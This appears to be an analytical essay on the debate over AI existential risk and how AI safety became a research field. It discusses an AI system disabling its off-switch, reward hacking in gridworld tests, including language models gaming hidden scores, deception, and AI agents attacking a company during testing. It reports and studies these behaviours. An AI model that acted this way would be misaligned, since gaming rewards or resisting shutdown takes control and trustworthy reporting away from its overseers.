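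In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues compared the warning to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. The four researchers pointed out that an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so this reasoning would let one remote danger outweigh everything else. Three of them worked at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. All four objected only to making the risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and did not want research on it to stop.

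These researchers are right about anyone who thinks the stakes settle the matter regardless of the odds. But the concern doesn't depend on infinite stakes. If AI has a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is 400 million. If the chance is one in a million, the expected number is 8,000, and plenty of other problems deserve attention first. So the disagreement depends on the probability, for which the evidence is poor.

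*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reviewed the record from 2023 to 2025 and found no cases of sustained self-improvement, AI with its own strategic awareness, or lethal misalignment that people could not correct. AI has advanced considerably since then. Lethal misalignment is also a bad test, because by the time anyone observed it, it would be too late to act. Milder signs are easier to study. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that leading models already show some deception, and Uuk and colleagues' review of 19 studies rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The complaint that there was nothing to test was largely accurate in 2015. By 2026 researchers could test whether a system deceives people or resists being switched off, but they still couldn't test whether such behaviour would ever lead to extinction.

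### People design and control the machines

LeCun's best-known objection is about motives. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because their primate ancestors used intelligence to gain dominance. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, they said, but AI systems did not evolve and have none. Intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate, they wrote, "any more than horns do". Female orangutans, for example, are among the most intelligent animals but do not seek dominance. In 2023 LeCun still called the idea of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*.

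The essay led to the public exchange with Russell, which is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell replied that the danger does not depend on instinct, and described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person.

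Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of the person switching the robot off is *p*. Setting out right away has an expected value of 1 − *p*, while pressing the button first has an expected value of 1, so pressing the button is the better plan however small *p* is.

LeCun did not dispute the arithmetic, but he denied that anyone would build the robot, because designers would include a penalty for harming people. If the penalty is *c*, pressing the button is worth only 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves the person alone if *c* is greater than *p*. LeCun thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without such a safeguard, and compared doing so to building cars without brakes. If the safeguard failed, people could correct the objective, attack the machine physically or build a second machine to neutralise it. Zador added that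 a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, so violence would rarely be its best option.

The penalty works for a button that the designers know about. Another participant, Richard Mallah, objected that there are too many caveats to write into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell a system before it is safe enough. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks years earlier, after problems appeared. Russell answered that this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both men were right about Facebook, which made the mistake and then corrected it. But Facebook's software could not resist correction, so the example doesn't show whether people could correct one that could resist.

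Bengio, trying to mediate, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people could solve the problem, but Russell was not. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, a later assessment, found confusion on both sides and expressed doubt that many people had changed their minds.

Richards and colleagues made a more practical argument for human control. They argued that a superintelligent machine would have good reason to keep people alive, because AI depends on them for electricity, chips and repairs. The machine would need people until mining, shipping, chip-making and construction were all fully automated, and people could intervene at every step of that automation.

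Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that a superintelligent machine could get past such checkpoints by manipulating people or making money on financial markets, so checkpoints are useful only before anyone builds it. They assume the machine has enormous abilities from the start, which is one of the things sceptics dispute. A less capable system might try the same things, fail, and alert everyone.

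Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to notice and fix dangerous behavior early. In their example, a company tells a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, the company shuts it down and redesigns it long before letting it make important decisions. They think keeping AI under control, even without aligning it, "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The difficult case is a system that behaves well in every test and changes once it has enough power. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it lying.

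This line of argument assumes that developers are careful, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI was not. By Newport's account, the company wanted a good result on a hacking test, so it gave AI agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran them in a poorly isolated environment, which led to attacks on the company Hugging Face. Newport compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will get through. He still thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale and expects "cyber mayhem" rather than catastrophe. But LeCun had asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes, and a leading company had now done something close to that. The episode is weaker evidence about whether people could regain control of a far more capable system.

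### Extinction distracts from present harms

Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender have been the best-known critics of attention to extinction risk. Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until, according to Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders in *AI Risks* (2023), Google dismissed her for pointing out the risks of ever-larger language models. Bender calls the attention to extinction a distraction from "discrimination, surveillance, pollution of the information ecosystem, data theft, labor exploitation". As examples of such harms already occurring, Schneier and Sanders mention hiring software that marks down women's résumés and contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay.

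In 2023 the editors of *Nature* took a similar position, calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes the passage to dispute it. Critics have also objected on behalf of poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) describes the wealthy world's concern with extinction as "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

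Richards and colleagues anticipated the usual answer, that society can deal with two problems at once. They wrote that governments pass only so many laws a year, and that a law that helps with one problem can make another worse. Restricting the release of AI models might keep a dangerous system out of the wrong hands, but it could also make AI less transparent and entrench monopolies. This is a better argument than the complaint about attention, because the conflict would remain even if everyone cared equally about both problems.

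Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that politicians had neglected present harms. California's governor, for example, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, so the team is not neutral, but anyone can check the bills. By 2025 policymakers were paying less attention to extinction risk, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*.

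In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated AI's dangers.

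The items about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which respondents thought more likely than catastrophe throughout. The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

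This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people forget about discrimination. But the critics worry mostly about regulators, funders and universities, which the experiments did not study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the effect on institutions is an open question. Nobody seems to have measured, for instance, whether philanthropic money for AI safety would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

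### Safety and ethics

The dispute over distraction is between two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics grew out of the social sciences, critical theory and applied ethics, and studies the fairness and accountability of systems already in use. AI safety took its early questions from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. If a hiring program rejects women, a safety researcher is likely to say that it has the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher asks who chose the objective and who gains from it. Safety researchers complain that calls for justice are hard to translate into changes to a program.

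The two sides are also divided socially. Schneier and Sanders observe that many leaders in AI ethics are women, people of colour or LGBTQ, and know what it is like to be harmed by an unfair system. They associate the warnings of extinction with a wealthy technical elite. People on either side could therefore easily hear an argument about priorities as one about whose lives count.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the rift by mapping who had written papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025.

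| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Papers on safety only | 2,874 |
| Papers on ethics only | 2,959 |
| Papers on both | 609 |
| Collaborations that stay within one community | 83.1% |
| Safety–ethics pairs of authors linked within five steps | 16.9% (21.5% expected by chance) |

About one collaboration in six crosses the divide between the two fields, but Roytburg and Miller's data suggest the divide is narrower than that figure implies. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched keywords from both fields. The study's percentages fit a calculation with only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either excluded these authors or assigned each of them to one field. If they excluded them, the finding that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field applies only to specialists.

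Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the two communities. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities. But the figure was still 53% when the labels were shuffled at random, so most of this concentration arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors. The rift in co-authorship is real but moderate, and the study does not show whether the two sides read each other's work. The nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers count against the idea that safety crowded ethics out of the conferences, though there might have been more ethics papers without the safety work.

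Some researchers have tried to connect the two subjects. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms from AI can make other threats to humanity worse, so work on those harms also reduces existential risk. Experts' worries also do not split neatly between the two. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three of 24 risk areas that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had picked at random, 12.5% would have picked each area. Only 26.8% picked the top area, weapons and cyberattacks, followed by centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). 21.6% picked dangerous capabilities, the nearest of these to the traditional concerns of AI safety.

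### Did companies invent the danger?

Gebru has called talk of extinction a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. The warning is decades older than the AI companies, so the popular version of the charge, that they made the danger up to advertise their products, is false. They can still profit from the warning.

Critics disagree about how AI companies profit from warnings about AI. The *Nature* editorial argued that talk of doom encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation. Schneier and Sanders thought that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted regulation because large companies could afford to comply with it and start-ups could not. Either is possible, but the same warning can hardly do much to both discourage regulation and promote it unless companies get the rules they would have chosen.

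Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while the risk of extinction from AI was in the headlines. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the headlines caused the growth, and ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. They also note that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI in 2024 of using restrictive agreements to keep staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company can benefit from vague talk about the power of AI and still be harmed by a specific complaint about its own conduct.

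Companies may well have gained from the warnings, but nobody has shown how much. Newport wants someone to intervene against these companies, but after talking to people connected to them, he has come to think they mostly mean what they say about superintelligence. He blames their belief in it for much of their irresponsible behaviour, since people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race tend to care less about the damage they do.

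The sceptics' motives are also open to suspicion. LeCun worked for Facebook when he dismissed the danger, and Ng worked for Baidu when he compared it to overpopulation on Mars. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that people whose salaries and reputations depend on building AI find it hard to accept that it may be unsafe.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, made the most thorough attempt to classify the scepticism. He sorted the objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety itself, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. His list shows how little sceptics have in common. Some think superintelligence is impossible, while others expect it and would be content to let it prevail over humans.

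Yampolskiy is less convincing about the sceptics. He compares the more extreme ones to people who deny climate change, and appeals to a consensus within the AI safety community. But many people joined that community because they were already worried, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among climate scientists. He concedes that the evidence about future superintelligent systems is weaker than the evidence about existing ones.

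His types of sceptic include people without expertise, AI researchers with the wrong expertise, people who haven't read the literature, people who have heard only weak versions of the argument, and people with a conflict of interest. He has no category for someone who knows the argument well and finds it unconvincing. LeCun would count as the wrong kind of expert with a conflict of interest, but that doesn't affect whether his safeguards would work.

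## How the concern became a set of research problems

When Nick Bostrom spoke to AI researchers in Phoenix in early 2016, Thomas Dietterich asked what experiment could test the idea of an intelligence explosion. That June, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley proposed a set of experiments on the less dramatic subject of accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined these as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from the poor design of a machine-learning system.

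"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described five problems that researchers could study immediately, and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. It mentioned superintelligence mainly to set it aside, arguing that public discussion had focused on extreme scenarios and that this focus could make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
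|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone like a sweet wrapper, because nobody has time to check every decision |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Use methods on a factory floor that are safe only in an office |

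### From a worry to a benchmark

The cleaning robot that disables its vision has the same fault as Omohundro's chess robot, which increases its win counter instead of playing. The cleaning robot's designers want a clean office, but they can reward it only based on what its sensors detect, so it can earn the reward by not seeing any mess.

Changing the reward may not fix the problem. A robot rewarded for each mess it removes may make messes in order to remove them, and one rewarded for the amount of bleach it uses may pour bleach down the drain. Capping the reward doesn't help either, because the robot can still reach the cap by shutting its eyes. Amodei and colleagues concluded that the problem has general causes, such as imperfect sensors, and is therefore a subject for research and not just one designer's careless mistake.

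*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested building simulated worlds in which a program can distort its own perception. Seventeen months later, researchers at DeepMind released one as part of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small worlds, each on a grid of at most ten cells by ten. In that world, a program waters tomatoes by walking onto them, and at every step it earns a reward for each tomato that looks watered. Each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at each step. If the program puts a bucket over its head, all the tomatoes look watered.

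The program gets the most reward by staying under the bucket. After 50 steps, a tomato watered at the start has only a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰) of never having dried out, but the reward is still at its maximum. Leike and colleagues therefore gave each world a second score, hidden from the program, which here counts the tomatoes that really are watered. They call a task a specification problem if the hidden score differs from the reward, and a robustness problem if the two are the same and the difficulty comes from something else, such as a change of surroundings.

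Another of the worlds gives a numerical example of the shutdown argument. The program gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. The direct route crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode, which lasts up to 100 steps. A button off the route disables the interruption. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour to the button adds 4. The direct route earns 40 points half the time and loses 100 the other half, an average of −30, while pressing the button first earns 36 every time. The designers want a program that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, but the program earns more on average by disabling it.

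Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning programs on these worlds. Both learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden scores wherever the two differed. This was predictable, because neither program had access to the hidden score, and the team admitted that the test might look unfair. A program had no way to distinguish the bucket from an ingenious sprinkler. The experiment was useful mainly because it gave other researchers a number to improve.

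*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) says its problems were chosen with AGI in mind, but a researcher can work on its tomato-watering world without believing that AGI will ever exist. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the gridworlds first among its single-agent benchmarks, ahead of simulated robots that must avoid collisions. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses five of the gridworlds and adds versions set in ordinary office work, such as moving a database.

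In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the worlds to language models as text. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 13.26 points of visible reward in the tomato world but only 3.41 on the hidden score. Some failures may come from confusion, because the instructions didn't state the goal. Another world is a boat race where a model can collect points by moving back and forth over one tile. Telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score there from −9 to 22, and a version of the same model that reasons at length scored 48 without that instruction.

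That reasoning model also did very well on the hidden score in the off-switch world, but because it misidentified the interruption tile as an object to collect and walked straight into it. A good score on such a test can therefore come from a mistake. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the gap between the two scores grew.

### Conferences, grants and students

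Researchers also needed money, colleagues and somewhere to publish. The Future of Life Institute brought about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics and law to Puerto Rico from January 2 to 5, 2015. Jaan Tallinn paid for it, according to the Cambridge centre on existential risk that he co-founded (CSER, 2015). The institute's review of its year, *2015* (Conn, 2015), reports that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the meeting, but essentially everyone had signed an open letter by the end.

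The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and endorsed a list of research priorities. Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Oxford wrote the first drafts, and more than 5,000 people eventually signed, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. Elon Musk cited the signatures as his reason for pledging $10 million. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The money gave other researchers a reason to take up the subject.

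Nearly 300 teams applied, and on July 1 the institute announced about $7 million for 37 of them. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of this and called the programme the field's first formal request for proposals. The winners included projects on autonomous weapons, the economic effects of AI, and systems that explain their decisions. Others, including those led by Russell and by Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, tried to get machines to learn what people value.

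The first safety workshop at a leading machine-learning conference followed on June 23, 2016, at ICML in New York. In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone can be confident that a system that has worked well will continue to do so, and gave driverless cars and surgical assistants as examples. The call did not mention extinction. Two of the six organisers came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A third was Dietterich, who had received one of the 2015 grants and had doubted Bostrom's intelligence explosion only months before the workshop.

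A second workshop under the same name, at NeurIPS that December, featured 29 papers. NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* describes its aim as strengthening "reliability engineering for machine learning". The co-sponsor, CSER, was more open about the strategy, writing in its own *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field". In 2019 the announcement of ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* workshop said that many present faults would probably get worse as systems became more advanced. Organisers did not put extinction-level risk on the programme until 2022. They believed theirs was the first workshop at a top conference to discuss it explicitly, and *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* offered $50,000 in awards for papers that explained their relevance to it.

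Open Philanthropy became the largest philanthropic funder. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, it gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017, started annual AI fellowships in 2018, and in 2019 gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Activities* records that Musk funded a second round of grants in 2018, worth $2 million and specifically for AGI safety. Tallinn's grants, many of them for AI safety, reached $15–20 million in 2021.

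Relying on a few rich donors was risky. *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* offered up to $500,000 for new tests, but the contest lost its funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. A smaller contest replaced it two years later, with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences (*$250K in Prizes*).

Training programmes and company teams turned some of this money and interest into papers. In one count, MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, led 48 safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026, more than any other organisation. Google DeepMind had at least one author on the most papers, 107, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51.

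### Did the money choose the topics?

Some researchers suspected that Open Philanthropy's money had influenced the questions in AI Impacts' surveys, and the same suspicion applies to the whole field. The influence is plain in some cases, such as a prize that paid researchers for papers discussing existential risk. A few people also had several roles. Dario Amodei, for example, advised Open Philanthropy on the 2015 applications and was the first author of *Concrete Problems* a year later.

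The 2015 AI safety grants also affected the choice of research topics, apparently unintentionally. The institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions then dropped out. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning, the technique that later produced advanced AI, was under-represented among the winners.

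But donors can't account for most of the later growth. In 2019 five of the nine safety papers at the main conferences had a known connection to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026 only 150 of 954 did. The search covered a fixed list of names and missed some acknowledgements, so the true number is higher, but it would have to be more than three times as high for the dedicated organisations to be responsible for most of the work. The other authors had their own reasons to study safety, and the most important was probably that language models didn't do what their users wanted.

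### Alignment as a product need

GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page. Users could often get it to do what they wanted, but this took skill. If a user asked it to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might continue with requests to explain gravity and the Big Bang, since a web page with one such request may well contain others. Jan Leike, who had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, used this example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

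Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came out of safety research. *Concrete Problems* had suggested, as a toy exercise, teaching a program to play Atari games from only a few direct reward signals. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which cites that paper, showed that people could train programs by comparing examples of the programs' behaviour. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, or about $36 of work at the American minimum wage.

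Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 with about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. If it gives one answer two points more than another, it is predicting that people will prefer that answer about 88% of the time.
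3. GPT-3 answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training adjusted GPT-3 to earn higher scores.

The result was InstructGPT. Its smallest version, with 1.3 billion adjustable values, gave answers that people preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Overall, InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where it should have used only the text supplied. The final training of the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself, or less than 2% as much. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second.)

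Alignment became commercially valuable because, as these figures show, customers would prefer a model with a little spent on alignment to a larger one that cost a hundred times as much. In January 2022 InstructGPT became the default model for OpenAI's customers, which OpenAI said was the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same kind of training.

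The tomato problem remains, because the reward model only estimates what people want, and training rewards the language model for scoring well on that estimate. OpenAI had told its contractors to favour answers that admit uncertainty. When someone asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer and that experts had several theories. It also usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. Alignment in this sense meant doing what the user asked, which is useful to a customer but doesn't make the system safe.

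Some people in AI safety think reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did harm by making AI more profitable. Christiano, who had helped start the work, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that it made little difference to companies' revenue, since imitating good answers works nearly as well. A reader replied that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had sped up the AI race as much as $10 billion of investment would have. Results from Ouyang and colleagues give the reader some support, since their contractors preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only on imitation about 73% of the time. The $10 billion estimate is much harder to defend, because Google and Microsoft might have started racing over some other product a year later.

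### How much safety research there is

The size of the field depends on what counts as safety. The narrower of two recent counts used a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS by its title and abstract. It counted only papers on the safety of advanced AI, and put work on fairness, and most work on truthfulness and ordinary reliability, in other categories.

| Year | Share on safety | Number on safety, out of all accepted |
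|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

Seven years after the Puerto Rico conference, still only one paper in a hundred was about safety. The share then rose eightfold in four years, with the largest jump in 2024, when the conferences accepted the first large batch of papers written after ChatGPT's release. This fits the view that useful language models did more to expand safety research than grants and workshops had. But leading researchers also began to warn about extinction in 2023, and the count doesn't distinguish the two influences. The early grants may also have trained the people who were ready to supervise the newcomers.

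The broader count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. It calls its definition "very broad", and ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* mentions algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning among the topics. Some people in AI safety objected to using the term this broadly, while others welcomed it, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

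Newer figures in ETO's *AI safety* cover 2019 to 2024. The 11,829 articles with an American author made up 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. American output grew 66% over the period and Chinese output grew 365%. The broad definition gives a smaller share than the narrow one because ETO compares safety articles with all English-language AI research, including nearly 200,000 articles on medicine, and because its figures stop in 2024.

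By one estimate, about 600 people worked full-time in technical safety research in 2025 and 500 in related work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The estimate relied partly on guesses from organisations' staff pages. It probably misses many of the people who now write safety papers, since most recent papers have no known connection to a safety organisation.

Of the 2,328 conference papers on safety, 657 concern interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and 457 concern alignment training. Only 34 are mainly about scheming and deception, and nine about control, meaning ways to limit the damage from a system that may be working against its users. Safety researchers publish much of their work on these last two subjects outside the conferences, but the imbalance is still large. The topics that grew most also help companies improve or understand their products.

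### Legitimacy without extinction

David Krueger, who worked in the field, recalls that around 2016 he would tell strangers at conferences he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and they would say that was cool and start talking about computer vision. A few years later, professors were telling students who wanted to work on alignment that it was a waste of time. Once language models needed alignment, the usual attitude became that the problem was real but not an existential risk. Krueger calls the version of safety that the field accepted "sanitized".

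He describes alignment as universally accepted within a few years of 2020, which is a little too early, since fewer than half of Gates's interviewees had heard of it in early 2022. The documents support his main point. The 2016 call for papers left out extinction, and even *Concrete Problems* put its most alarming idea in a technical aside. Amodei and colleagues observed there that a machine whose reward passes through a person has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

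Krueger worries that safety research is hard to tell apart from ordinary product improvement, and that companies will align systems well enough to make them very useful but not well enough to make them safe. He had worked on learned rewards himself, and when he and others wrote a research agenda on them, he insisted on acknowledging that the method gives no assurance that the resulting system can be trusted.

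In response to the general complaint, Ouyang and colleagues concede that work on current systems does not deal with problems that would arise only with superhuman ones. But they say it shows what works and what doesn't, while earlier alignment research had mostly been theory or experiments in tiny artificial worlds. Their results include two that nobody could have worked out from first principles. InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about computer code, although nearly all its feedback concerned English prose. Their contractors also agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was no single set of human preferences for the model to learn.

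This is a good defence of studying existing systems, but it doesn't remove Krueger's worry. InstructGPT's contractors could usually tell a good answer from a bad one, whereas the hardest case in the original argument is a machine whose work people can no longer judge.

Leaving out extinction probably won collaborators. Gates and Burns found that researchers generally preferred technical texts to philosophical ones. Dietterich, for example, took up the problems without the larger claim. He helped organise the first workshop but later refused to answer AI Impacts' survey.

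## How advances in AI systems changed researchers' minds

Unlike Dietterich, some prominent researchers accepted the larger claim about extinction, or moved towards it, from 2023 onwards. They said that what new AI systems could do had influenced them more than any new argument.

Gains in AI systems' capabilities, their misbehavior in tests, and the problems they cause outside tests can each provide evidence about a different part of the argument for extinction risk.

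| Evidence | Step of the argument it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Systems become more capable | AI may surpass people at most intellectual work | Which goals such systems would have |
| Systems misbehave in tests | Their goals may differ from the intended ones, and they may resist correction | Whether they would do the same in real use |
| Systems cause incidents outside tests | People could lose control | Whether people could fail to regain it |

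A researcher who dismissed warnings about advanced AI only because AGI seemed a century away should reconsider when a chatbot does something he hadn't expected until 2050. Someone who thinks designers will always build in safeguards has much less reason to reconsider.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton changed his mind while trying to build AI that used less electricity. According to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, he tried to make it work more like the brain, which runs on about 12 watts. ChatGPT, by one estimate, used a gigawatt-hour a day. Hinton's brain-like systems used less power but performed worse, and they could pass on what they had learned only slowly, as a teacher does with students.

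Hinton argued that thousands of copies of one neural network can study different data and pool what they learn by exchanging their adjustable values. Bengio repeats this argument in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* and puts human speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, reading GPT-3's 175 billion values aloud, at 16 bits each, would take about 2,300 years.

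Hinton had believed for fifty years that the brain would stay ahead of AI for the foreseeable future. "I suddenly decided I was wrong," he told Toronto Life. The failure of his own brain-like systems is weak support for his new view, since he may just not have found the brain's method. The ease of copying digital systems is much stronger support, because it follows from how computers work.

ChatGPT impressed Geoffrey Hinton by explaining why jokes were funny. He now thought AI might become smarter than people in five to 20 years, whereas in 2015 he had told Nick Bostrom to expect it no sooner than 2070. His view on whether people could control such AI changed less, since he had already been doubtful in 2015. In 2023 he added an argument for why machines would seek control, saying that "a natural subgoal for any goal is to get more control". Omohundro had described this idea, known as instrumental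 convergence, fifteen years earlier.

In May 2023 Hinton announced that he was leaving Google, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which he thought had behaved responsibly. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, called the warning a "thunderclap", because people in this debate rarely change sides and Hinton was the field's most influential figure. Researchers who had tried the same chatbots without becoming concerned now had a reason to look again, though his reaction provided no evidence about the systems that they couldn't check for themselves.

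### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio had known the argument for worrying about advanced AI for years. He had debated it with David Krueger in Montreal, and he later read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He writes that he understood Russell's case intellectually but carried on as before. Human-level AI seemed to him decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too limited to feel threatening. He also assumed that human-level AI would differ so much from existing methods that nobody could yet design safeguards for it.

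When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more struck by how well it worked. It had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, was better at deliberate reasoning. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably kept much the same underlying design and used more computing power and more or better training. He had spent over two years on a method that might supply the reasoning still missing. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between five and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

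Bengio had come across the argument for concern about advanced AI before the speed of progress alarmed him. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. His case suggests that unfamiliarity with the arguments was not the main obstacle to concern, at least for him.

To explain the delay, he writes that people want to think their work does good, so they dismiss the idea that it might be destructive or find comfort in reassuring arguments. He told TIME that the experience was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. It took him all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

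Bengio wrote this within months of the events, so it is better evidence than a recollection from ten years later. But people are poor judges of their own motives, and his essay contains a simpler explanation, which is that someone who expects human-level AI to be a century away has little reason to worry about it. Wishful thinking is needed to explain the delay only if it also made human-level AI seem that far away, and Bengio doesn't claim that it did. He does accept that bias may also affect people who are worried, including himself, and he says in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would really like someone to convince him that there is no need to worry.

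### Nicholas Carlini

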